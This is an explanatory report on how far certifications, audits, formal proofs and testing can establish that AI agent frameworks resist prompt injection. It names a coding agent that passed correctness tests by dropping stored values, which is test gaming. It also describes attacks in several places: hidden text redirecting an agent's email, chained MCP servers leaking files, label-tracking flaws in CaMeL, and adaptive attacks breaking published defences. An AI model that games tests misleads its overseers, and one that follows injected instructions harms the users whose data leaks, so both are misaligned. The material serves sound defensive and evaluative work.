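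The table also shows that the trusted computing base of the approval claim includes two things outside the target of evaluation, the authorization server and the network rules. They are therefore listed as assumptions, and the evaluator does not test them at the firm. The firm has to check them itself or pay for a wider evaluation. Common Criteria has separate packages for products built from components that have already been evaluated individually, because two sound components can still fail when connected.

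Leaving out the model makes the evaluation feasible. From EAL2 upwards, the developer has to supply a design that lets the evaluator understand how the security functions work, and nobody can write one for how a large language model decides which instructions to follow. EAL1 requires much less, so a laboratory might be able to evaluate a whole agent at that level, but EAL1 is meant for cases where the threats are not serious.

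Because of the exclusion, the certificate would support only the claim that, under the stated assumptions, this version of the gateway delivers no outside email without a matching permission. It would not support the claim "our agent is certified secure", because the agent could still misstate a settlement offer in a summary or persuade a tired user to approve the wrong message. If a seller puts the certificate's logo beside the name of the whole agent, readers may wrongly believe that the evaluator examined all of it.

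Because the target excludes the language model, the certificate still applies if the firm replaces the model. But if the developer changes the gateway, the new version has no certificate until the certification body accepts the change as minor or a laboratory evaluates it again. The firm may then have to choose between a certified version with a known bug and a repaired version that is usually safer but has no certificate.

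Changes outside the gateway are easier to miss. Suppose someone gives the agent a calendar tool that sends invitations with attachments through a different server. The gateway and its certificate haven't changed, but documents can now leave without approval because one of the assumptions is now false.

The Common Criteria portal lists certified products and publishes their Security Targets, so readers can look there for any certificate an agent framework is said to have. The parts of the Security Target to read first are the target of evaluation and the assumptions.

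### "Validated" and "compliant"

In encryption, the word "validated" can distinguish a checked claim from an unchecked one. The US standard FIPS 140 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and protect keys. A module is "FIPS validated" once an accredited laboratory has tested it and a joint US and Canadian government programme has accepted the results, issued a numbered certificate and added the module to a public list.

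"FIPS compliant" has no comparable process behind it. A developer may use it to mean that the product contains a validated module, that it uses approved algorithms, or that the developer believes it would pass validation. Any of these may be true, but no one outside the company has to check. A buyer can check whether the product contains a validated module by asking for the certificate number and comparing the listed module and version with those in the product.

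Even a genuine validation covers only the module, in the versions and settings that were tested. A framework could contain a validated module and still send some of its data through other code. Validated encryption also would not stop a prompt injection. If the agent sends the folder to an attacker over an encrypted connection, the attacker can still read the documents.

### Audits, management systems and self-declared tiers

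Agent vendors also cite schemes that don't assess a fixed version of a product. A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls over a service. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a three-level standard for verifying applications. OSSASAI is an open-source standard for AI agents, also with three levels, and AIUC-1 is a commercial certification for agents.

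| Scheme | Who checks | Against what | For how long | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Accounting firm | Criteria of the US accountants' institute (AICPA) and the company's description of its system | One date, or a past period of some months | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body, normally accredited | Requirements for a management system | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | The organisation |
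| OWASP levels | Anyone, including the developer | Published list of requirements for the level | No fixed period | Whoever orders the check |
| OSSASAI L1 and L2 | The organisation itself is enough | Published list of controls | One year | The organisation |
| OSSASAI L3 | Independent assessor | Longer list of controls, with formal verification | One year | Not specified |
| AIUC-1 | Accredited auditor and AIUC | AIUC's requirements, which it updates quarterly | One year, with quarterly tests | The vendor |

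For a SOC 2 Type 1 report, accountants assess whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period. If the firm included its approval rule among those controls, an accountant might pick 40 external emails from the last six months and look for a matching approval for each. This would provide evidence about the system in daily use, which a laboratory evaluation does not. But the sample would come mostly or entirely from days when nobody was attacking, and the accountant would not normally try to get a message past the gateway.

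The company also decides what to include in the description, so a SOC 2 report could be entirely favourable without mentioning the agent. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says that SOC 2 does not cover agent-specific risks such as prompt injection.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines whether an organisation has assigned responsibilities for AI, assesses its risks and follows its own procedures. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) reports that a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. This gives the auditors some outside supervision, but certification still does not involve testing any agent. An organisation could carefully assess a vulnerability in its agent, record a decision to accept the risk, and keep its certificate without fixing the problem.

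OWASP does not certify products. A claim that an application meets level 2 of OWASP's verification standard may be based on weeks of work by hired testers or on an afternoon with a checklist. The level identifies the requirements but not who checked them or how, so buyers still have to ask.

OSSASAI is more specific about agents. Its controls include approval for high-risk actions, sandboxes for untrusted material and limits on outgoing data. An organisation chooses its level based on the deployment's risk. L1 is for one user on one machine, L2 for a known team on a network, and L3 for public systems or regulated data. For L1 and L2, the organisation needs only to assess itself and pass an automated audit script, while L3 requires an independent assessment, yearly penetration tests and machine-checkable proofs.

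The levels therefore combine the difficulty of the environment with the quality of the evidence. The same document's comparison with Common Criteria, which matches L1 to EAL1–2 and L2 to EAL3–4, can mislead. Even EAL1 includes tests by an independent evaluator, whereas an L2 organisation may do all the checking itself, so calling L2 equivalent to EAL4 would be a considerable exaggeration.

OSSASAI also appears to be an early draft. Its summary table shows 19 mandatory controls at L2, but the detailed lists contain only 17, so two organisations could declare the same level after doing different work. The template for a public declaration has the same date for the assessment and its expiry, next to a note that the result is valid for a year. Still, an organisation using the template must give the product's version, the type of assessment and any missing controls, which is more than most security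 pages provide.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) was founded to combine certification and audits for AI agents with insurance. Fortune (2025) reported its public launch in July 2025, with $15 million from investors. A year later, AIUC described its certification process in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Auditors accredited for AIUC-1 assess a vendor's controls. AIUC runs repeated technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material.

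The best argument for AIUC-1 is that it covers risks the older schemes leave out and requires testers to attack the agent. The July 2026 requirements include outside tests of tool calls at least every three months, in which testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says that an auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. Sensiba sells these audits, so its claim that no other agent certification is as technically grounded deserves some caution. But a buyer choosing between two otherwise similar vendors would learn more about their agents' resistance to prompt injection from these tests than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

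Zeltser, a security executive, accepts that the report is useful evidence but has three reservations. One is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data to submit. Developers also choose the target of evaluation under the Common Criteria, but they must describe it in a Security Target that buyers can read. Zeltser advises AIUC-1 buyers to ask for similar detail about the agent, tools, model versions and data flows, because a certificate for "the agent" may not cover the product they use.

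His next concern is that vendors also choose their auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. It emphasises that it acts only as an assessor and not as a consultant, which is a real safeguard for its own part of the work.

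Zeltser worries most about AIUC's combination of roles. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps the customer find and repair gaps before it tests the agent. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

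AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify carefully, since AIUC loses money if certified agents cause losses. The argument has some merit, but it depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears itself, how many certified vendors buy its insurance, and whether the policies cover the harm in question. A client whose confidential documents leak may suffer damage that no policy pays for. AIUC would need to publish figures on these points before outsiders could judge the incentive's strength.

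AIUC concedes several points to its critics. It discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, warns that relying on a few assurance providers can cause "correlated false confidence", and says certification should not be treated as a synonym for assurance. It also argues that a provider's certificate cannot by itself show that a customer has configured an agent properly.

Even a strict audit might not answer the question of the firm's client. AIUC-1 divides its controls into "shoulds" and "mays". Limits on which tools an agent can call are among the "shoulds", but human approval for sensitive operations is a "may", which AIUC describes as supplemental. A vendor could apparently get a certificate without requiring a person to approve external emails. A client who wants evidence for that rule has to ask whether the auditor tested this control and what the tests found.

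The client should also ask what has changed since the audit. AIUC recommends that institutions reassess the affected parts of an agent after material changes, which may include new model versions, system prompts, tools, permissions and approval thresholds. Vendors can change several of these within a month, but the full audit happens only once a year. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to request the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

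## What can be proved about an agent framework?

EAL7, the highest Common Criteria level, requires formal methods only for a product's specification and high-level design. Formal verification, as used here, goes further by proving that the code itself meets its specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Researchers have done this for a few small programs.

Every such proof has the form "under assumptions A, program or model M satisfies specification S". For the firm's approval check, M could be the check's source code, and S could be the rule that the gateway delivers no email to an outside address without a matching permission. A would include a correct compiler, a working processor, a secret signing key and an accurate list of outside addresses. The proof would cover every possible message, including those no tester would think to send, but it would not guarantee S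 if the signing key leaked.

### seL4 and its assumptions

seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It keeps the programs on a machine apart and controls which memory and devices each of them may use. Klein and colleagues published the central proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). Their specification describes precisely what each request to the kernel should do, and they proved that the C code never does anything the specification rules out. This excludes whole classes of flaws at once. For example, no request from a program can make the kernel write past the end of a buffer. The proof took about 200,000 lines and the project about 20 person-years, so nobody is likely to do the same for a framework with hundreds of packages.

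Klein and colleagues also listed their assumptions: that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the handling of processor caches, and the hardware all work correctly. In 2013, researchers removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled program against the C code. Other proofs showed that the kernel protects each program's data from other programs if the permissions are set up properly. These proofs don't cover timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long something takes. The hardware assumption can also fail. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and a proof about C code can't rule this out.

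The firm could run its approval check on seL4 as a small separate program alongside the large mail server. The kernel's proof would then support the claim that a bug in the spam filter cannot alter the check's memory. The proof would not show that the check compares the right addresses, or even that it ever rejects a message.

### How CaMeL handles a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents CaMeL, the best-known attempt to get guarantees from the software around the model. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL extends Willison's earlier "dual-LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and uses tools but never reads outside material, while another reads outside material but has no tools.

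Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to summarise the settlement offers in a folder and email the summary to the client, whose address is in one of the documents. The planning model receives only this request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
docs = read_folder("Matter 12")
address = ask_reader("Find the client's email address", docs)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the settlement offers", docs)
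send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

The plan is complete before the agent opens any document. Each `ask_reader` line calls the quarantined model, which reads the documents and returns a value. Hidden text in the opposing side's letter can influence that value, but it cannot add a fifth line to the program or choose a different tool. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this as separating control flow (which steps run) from data flow (which values they use).

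The dual-LLM pattern offers no further protection, and Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in it. The hidden text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program's last line would then send the summary to the attacker, even though the program ran exactly as planned.

CaMeL therefore attaches labels called capabilities to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. A custom interpreter runs the program, updates the labels and checks them against a policy before each tool call. In the example, `address` comes from a folder that contains outside material, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop `send_email` or make the agent ask the lawyer to confirm the address. The interpreter is the reference monitor, so the claim about recipients does not depend on how either model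 behaves.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel, with injection attacks hidden in the data. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Other researchers have measured larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL solved 29 of 97 AgentDojo tasks, while none of 629 attacks succeeded. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Randori's plans may "endorse" a value, that is, mark it as trusted even though it came from outside. The table counts only the attack runs that finished.

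| Agent and model | Tasks solved without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement, MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

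CaMeL plans before it reads untrusted data, and this stopped almost every attack even with its policies off. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. Switching the policies on stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the number of tasks CaMeL solved by nearly half.

These results do not refute the 77%, because the models, code and selection of tasks differ. Both papers also compare CaMeL with a system of their own, and with only 16 banking tasks the margins of error are wide (about 27 percentage points either way for CaMeL with policies on). But a buyer shouldn't assume the loss will be only seven points in another setting.

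CaMeL also makes the agent more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that an agent with CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL, and $11.57 with an added consistency check on web pages.

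The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) first had to add a description of the output format to every tool. The researchers regard this as a modest, one-time task. Writing the policies and keeping them current takes more work. Willison also worries that users who have to approve too many actions will start approving everything.

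### What "provable" leaves out

Debenedetti and colleagues call CaMeL's security provable. They argue that no tool call can violate a policy if the interpreter handles labels correctly and the policies are right. They did not publish a machine-checked proof that the interpreter handles labels correctly. Garby and colleagues report that Debenedetti's team named formalisation as a "crucial direction" for further work.

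Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to update a variable's label. In one of their examples, a program sets a variable to true, then resets it to false unless an account balance is high. CaMeL raises the variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the balance is high, the program skips the reset, so the variable is still labeled public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable.

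Secrets can also leak through the ordinary Python loop that wraps the interpreter and retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, and nothing tracks labels in the loop, so repeated runs can reveal the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text made the result trusted.

An outside attacker does not write the plan in CaMeL, so the trick with the skipped branch would work only if the planning model happened to produce such code. The mistake with inserted text seems more serious in practice, because ordinary plans routinely insert values into text.

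A perfect interpreter would still leave several kinds of harm outside the guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps:

- CaMeL trusts the user's request. If the lawyer pastes part of the opposing side's letter into it, the hidden text reaches the planning model.
- An attacker can manipulate what the agent writes, such as the offer in `summary`, without breaking a policy about recipients.
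- Side channels, such as timing, can reveal information without any forbidden tool call.

Another limit arises when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The plan endorsed the file, as the task required. Without endorsement the attack failed, but a genuine bill would have failed too. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was also of this kind, and Debenedetti and colleagues place it outside their threat model. Labels identify the file as the source of the payment details, which the user already knew, but cannot establish whether the bill is genuine.

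Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues, 2025), also labels data and keeps planning separate from outside material. Unlike CaMeL, it has a noninterference theorem, a proof that untrusted data cannot influence anything labelled as trusted. Garby and colleagues explain that the theorem covers one fixed agent loop with any set of tools, whereas CaMeL can run whatever plan the model writes. FIDES gives a weaker guarantee for secrets, because it does not track what an observer could learn from which branch a program takes. It also has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, but Costa and colleagues did not use it in their evaluation.

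### Designs, policies and running code

The FIDES theorem, like most proofs about agents, applies to a design. In these proofs, M is a mathematical description of the system, and the program a customer installs may differ from it.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves two theorems about an architecture called Agentic Redux. Suppose two agents act independently and share a budget of $100,000, but each knows only its own part of the system. If one spends $45,000 and the other spends $60,000, they break the limit, although each agent's own spending is below it. In Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A "meta-agent" with access to the whole state checks each proposal against a list of invariants, which are rules that must always hold, and either carries it out or refuses it. Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever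 the agents propose, even after a prompt injection, and that the log contains exactly one entry for each decision.

Sterling's abstract describes the executions as "semantically guaranteed to be correct", which means only that they respect the listed invariants. He excludes badly chosen invariants from the guarantee and assumes that the sandbox and the rest of the surrounding software work. That assumption matters because an agent may use tools while it prepares a proposal, and a tool that could send email directly would bypass both the invariants and the log, as with PunkGo. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer that watches for the behaviour his theorems rule out.

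Researchers can also search a design for failures. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for five protocols that connect agents to tools or to other agents, including the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its system, AgentThread, turns the text of a protocol into a model in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of steps for one that violates a security property. When it finds one, AgentThread replays the sequence against real software if it can.

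Zheng and colleagues report 35 findings about the protocols' specifications, supported by 80 tests on real software. They report 30 further failures that appear only when protocols or servers work together. In one such attack, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to convert files. Hidden text on a page makes the agent read a private file through the second server and send it out through the first. Each server works as intended, and no specification makes anyone responsible for preventing the combination.

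Zheng and colleagues count a finding as a violation only if it breaks something the protocol's text says developers "must" do. Others among the 35 findings concern recommendations, or safeguards that the researchers think a protocol should have. The researchers also allow for errors in their model, which may permit a sequence that the real protocol does not, so they rely on the replay for evidence about actual software.

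In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) define a mathematical model of MCP and four security properties, and report that their proposed architecture covers 91% of the threats in their own list. They call this coverage theoretical, meaning that the design includes something meant to address those threats but has not been tested against an attacker.

A proof can also be about a policy. Amazon Web Services has a tool called Zelkova that translates a customer's access rules into logic and checks, for example, whether they let the public read a private store of files. A similar tool could check whether any sequence of permitted actions sends a document outside without approval. The answer would depend on how someone had described each action. A proof about Claude Code's list of permitted commands would have exposed the problem with `ping` only if the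 description of `ping` had included its ability to send data out.

Proofs about running code are the hardest to obtain, and for agents they are very recent. Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, in Lean, a system for writing programs and machine-checked proofs together. Their theorems describe the same interpreter that calls the language model, which they believe is a first for agent software. They prove that a result with a given label depends only on inputs that the label allows, even when the interpreter runs new code that the model has written. A fully compromised model therefore could not get untrusted data past a check unless its plan contained an endorsement.

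The theorem holds only if the developer labels each source correctly and puts a check on each sensitive tool. It does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes, and the network connection to the model lies outside the verified code. In the banking tests, the accounts and files were simulated inside the program. Garby and colleagues leave a general treatment of outside tools, through which a real agent does its damage, to later work.

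### The gaps around a proof

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps that no proof can close. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what the specification requires, and the model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in the proof and those in the real world.

In one example, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under each name. The agent made it six times faster by no longer storing the values, and the result still passed every correctness test. The values in the benchmark were predictable, so the program could regenerate them on request. The specification had a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users put into it. The predictable test data was a model gap, because real users store arbitrary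 values. A proof based on the same specification and the same assumption about the data would also have accepted the program.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) uses an older definition of correctness from the software engineers Zave and Jackson. A development is correct if the program satisfies the specification, and if the specification and the assumptions about the environment together guarantee what people require. Formal verification establishes the first condition. The second can also be proved once the requirements and assumptions are written down, but logic cannot establish that the written requirements match what people want or that the assumptions are true of the world.

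Either problem could affect the firm. Its rule requires a person to approve every external email, and a user who approves 200 messages with one click may satisfy it. If the partners wanted someone to read each message, the specification is wrong. If an administrator later copies the server's signing key to a badly protected backup, an assumption becomes false even if the specification is right.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can certify that these gaps are closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, and a list of relevant conditions can always omit one. The gaps can still shrink. In an experiment with AI coding agents, Sion and April found that a verifier that had not written the program caught more planted faults than the builder's tests did, and revealed ambiguities in the specification.

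Software with machine-checked proofs can still have bugs, which tend to be outside the parts that the proofs cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through testing and code review, in three such systems: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Some could crash servers or return wrong results. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were at the boundary with unverified code, such as the parts that handle files and network messages, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

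In the same year, Vanhoef and Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had already proved that its procedure for agreeing on an encryption key was secure. The attack made a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset certain counters and let an attacker decrypt some messages. The attack did not contradict the proof, because the proof's model did not cover when a device should install the key.

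These cases are a reason to test the parts of a verified system that the proofs don't cover. They also favor verification, since none of the sixteen bugs was in the proved protocols. A firm with a verified approval check could concentrate its testers on the code that reads incoming messages, the handling of the signing key and the list of outside addresses.

Specialists seem to value rules for agents' permissions at least as much as formal proofs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields for *AI Security Priorities* (2026). They ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth.

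### A proof that some defences must fail

Mathematics can also establish what a defence cannot do. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the language model receives it. They give every prompt x a score f(x) for how far the model's behaviour departs from what is acceptable, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper D turns x into D(x). Their main theorem has these premises:

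- The possible prompts form a connected space, one that does not fall into separate pieces.
- The score changes continuously, so a small change in the prompt makes only a small change in the score.
- Some prompts are safe, and some have scores above τ.
- The wrapper is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

The wrapper therefore cannot bring every score below τ. For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x, and τ = 0.5. The wrapper leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged because those prompts are safe. Since it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and the score there is 0.5, which is not below τ. In the general proof, the wrapper must likewise leave every limit of safe prompts unchanged, and some of those limits score exactly τ.

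This result is weaker than it may sound because a prompt exactly on the threshold may produce nothing worse than an awkward refusal, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. To show that clearly unsafe prompts survive, they need a further condition, which is roughly that the danger grows faster than the wrapper can reduce it. Formally, the condition is G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is how steeply the score rises at the threshold, K limits how far apart the wrapper can move two similar prompts, and ℓ is how quickly the score changes in the direction the wrapper moves them.

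Their experiments do not show that real wrappers meet this condition. Of the 82 kinds of prompt they mapped for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, 66 were unsafe. In the one test where the wrapper changed the prompts and the condition held, they had designed the wrapper to move prompts in directions that barely changed the score. The theorem predicted that three kinds of prompt would stay unsafe, and they did, as did 65 others. When they tried a wrapper that could make large jumps across the map, no unsafe prompts remained, but that wrapper was not continuous, so the theorem did not apply to it.

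Bhatt and colleagues checked about 360 theorems in Lean. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the premises, but Lean cannot determine whether the premises describe language models. Real prompts are sequences of separate tokens, and a wrapper can treat two almost identical prompts quite differently. The paper also includes a version for finite sets of prompts, which does not assume continuity. It shows that a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter can do this by replacing every attack with the same harmless sentence. Such a filter is hard to build because it must recognise every attack, a problem the theorem does not address.

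Bhatt and colleagues exclude hard blocklists, filters on the model's output, human review and changes to the system's architecture from their theorem. The theorem also does not cover the firm's gateway, because the gateway acts on finished emails rather than prompts and its decision is deliberately discontinuous, so that changing one character of an approved message invalidates the permission. Nor does it cover CaMeL's policy checks. The theorem is therefore no reason to doubt a proof about enforcement outside the model.

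## What can testing show?

Suppose the firm sends 15,000 unapproved test emails to outside addresses, and its gateway stops every one. The test runs code that a proof may leave out, such as the part that reads incoming messages. But a gateway that lets through one unapproved email in 50,000 would probably pass the same test, so the firm needs to know how high the failure rate could be.

### The rule of three

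Let p be the chance that any one unapproved email gets through. If the trials are independent, the chance that none gets through in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons might otherwise assume that a complication they have never seen carries no risk.

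For 15,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.02%, or 200 failures per million emails. The true rate may be far lower, but the test doesn't show that. The 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed, but with so few trials the upper bound is higher, at 1.5%.

To claim a rate of at most one in a million, the firm would need about three million clean trials. If one email got through, it would need about 4.7 million trials in total for the same claim. A gateway can process millions of test messages quickly, but an agent that takes a minute per task would need nearly six years of running time for three million trials, though this could be split across many copies.

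### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of the inputs the system will receive later. Suppose one message in ten million gets through because of an odd way of writing the address. Three million random test emails would probably miss it, and the bound would be correct for ordinary mail. But an attacker who discovers that format can use it in every message, so the failure rate for that attacker's messages is 100%.

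An attacker also learns from each attempt, so the attempts are not independent. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attacks in each round. One defence placed security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. In the first 250 attacks, the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in round 277 a leak scored 0.95. Someone who stopped one round earlier would have seen about 2,760 attacks without a serious leak, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of such leaks. Every defence that eventually failed had a long run of minor leaks or none, then a sudden breakthrough.

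Security researchers distinguish between static tests, in which the attacks are fixed in advance, and adaptive tests, in which the attacker revises the attacks in response to the defence. For both, they usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

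| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | Every case tested |
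| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks the input with a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the three prompting defences, had looked strong in a static test. When Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark against them, the attack success rate was as low as 1%. Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% in static testing.

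People were better attackers than the automated methods. In an online competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence that survives an automated adaptive attack may therefore still fail against a determined person. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

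These figures don't predict how often a deployed product will fail. The researchers gave themselves generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, since the benchmarks differed. None of the twelve defences enforces a policy on tool calls the way CaMeL does, so the results are not evidence against that design.

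Other researchers have measured different rates for some of the same defences. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, held a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The contestants knew how the defences worked and wrote 208,095 distinct attack prompts. When the researchers later replayed attacks from the contest, the attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 58% against GPT-4o. Attacks on Meta SecAlign have thus succeeded 2%, 32% and 96% of the time in three tests, which suggests that the rate depends on the tasks and the attacker as well as the defence.

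He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive tests in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. Across seven defences, the most successful adaptive attack had a success rate that was on average 15.8 percentage points higher than that of the most successful static attack. The comparison is uneven because the static attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable. They also report that their new defence kept the success rate below 10% against each of six adaptive attacks. This is encouraging, but several defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests.

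### A stronger attacker for the same model

By autumn 2026, some models seemed nearly immune to prompt injection. Human-written attacks from a Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a more capable attacker would do better in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 artificial scenarios in which an agent works on a user's request while an attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool. The attacker was a group of 16 agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

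Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested. With the same model running the attack, it resisted in 87% of scenarios for the first 150 attempts and in 66% over the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% of scenarios for the first 150 attempts and in 10% over the full budget. Three openly available models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1% of scenarios over the full budget.

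The attacker's skill mattered as much as the number of attempts. When the weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attack, Argon resisted 150 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The rule of three would suggest that at most 3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, but that bound applies only to the weaker attacker. With Argon as the attacker, 13% of scenarios were vulnerable within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. Anyone who relies on such a test for a year has to expect attackers to gain access to better models during that time.

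These results describe models, not finished products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and the protections outside the model. The attacker's goals were deliberately harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure, because a model may refuse an obviously dangerous action without noticing that the instruction came from an attacker. The success rate for stealing documents could well be lower.

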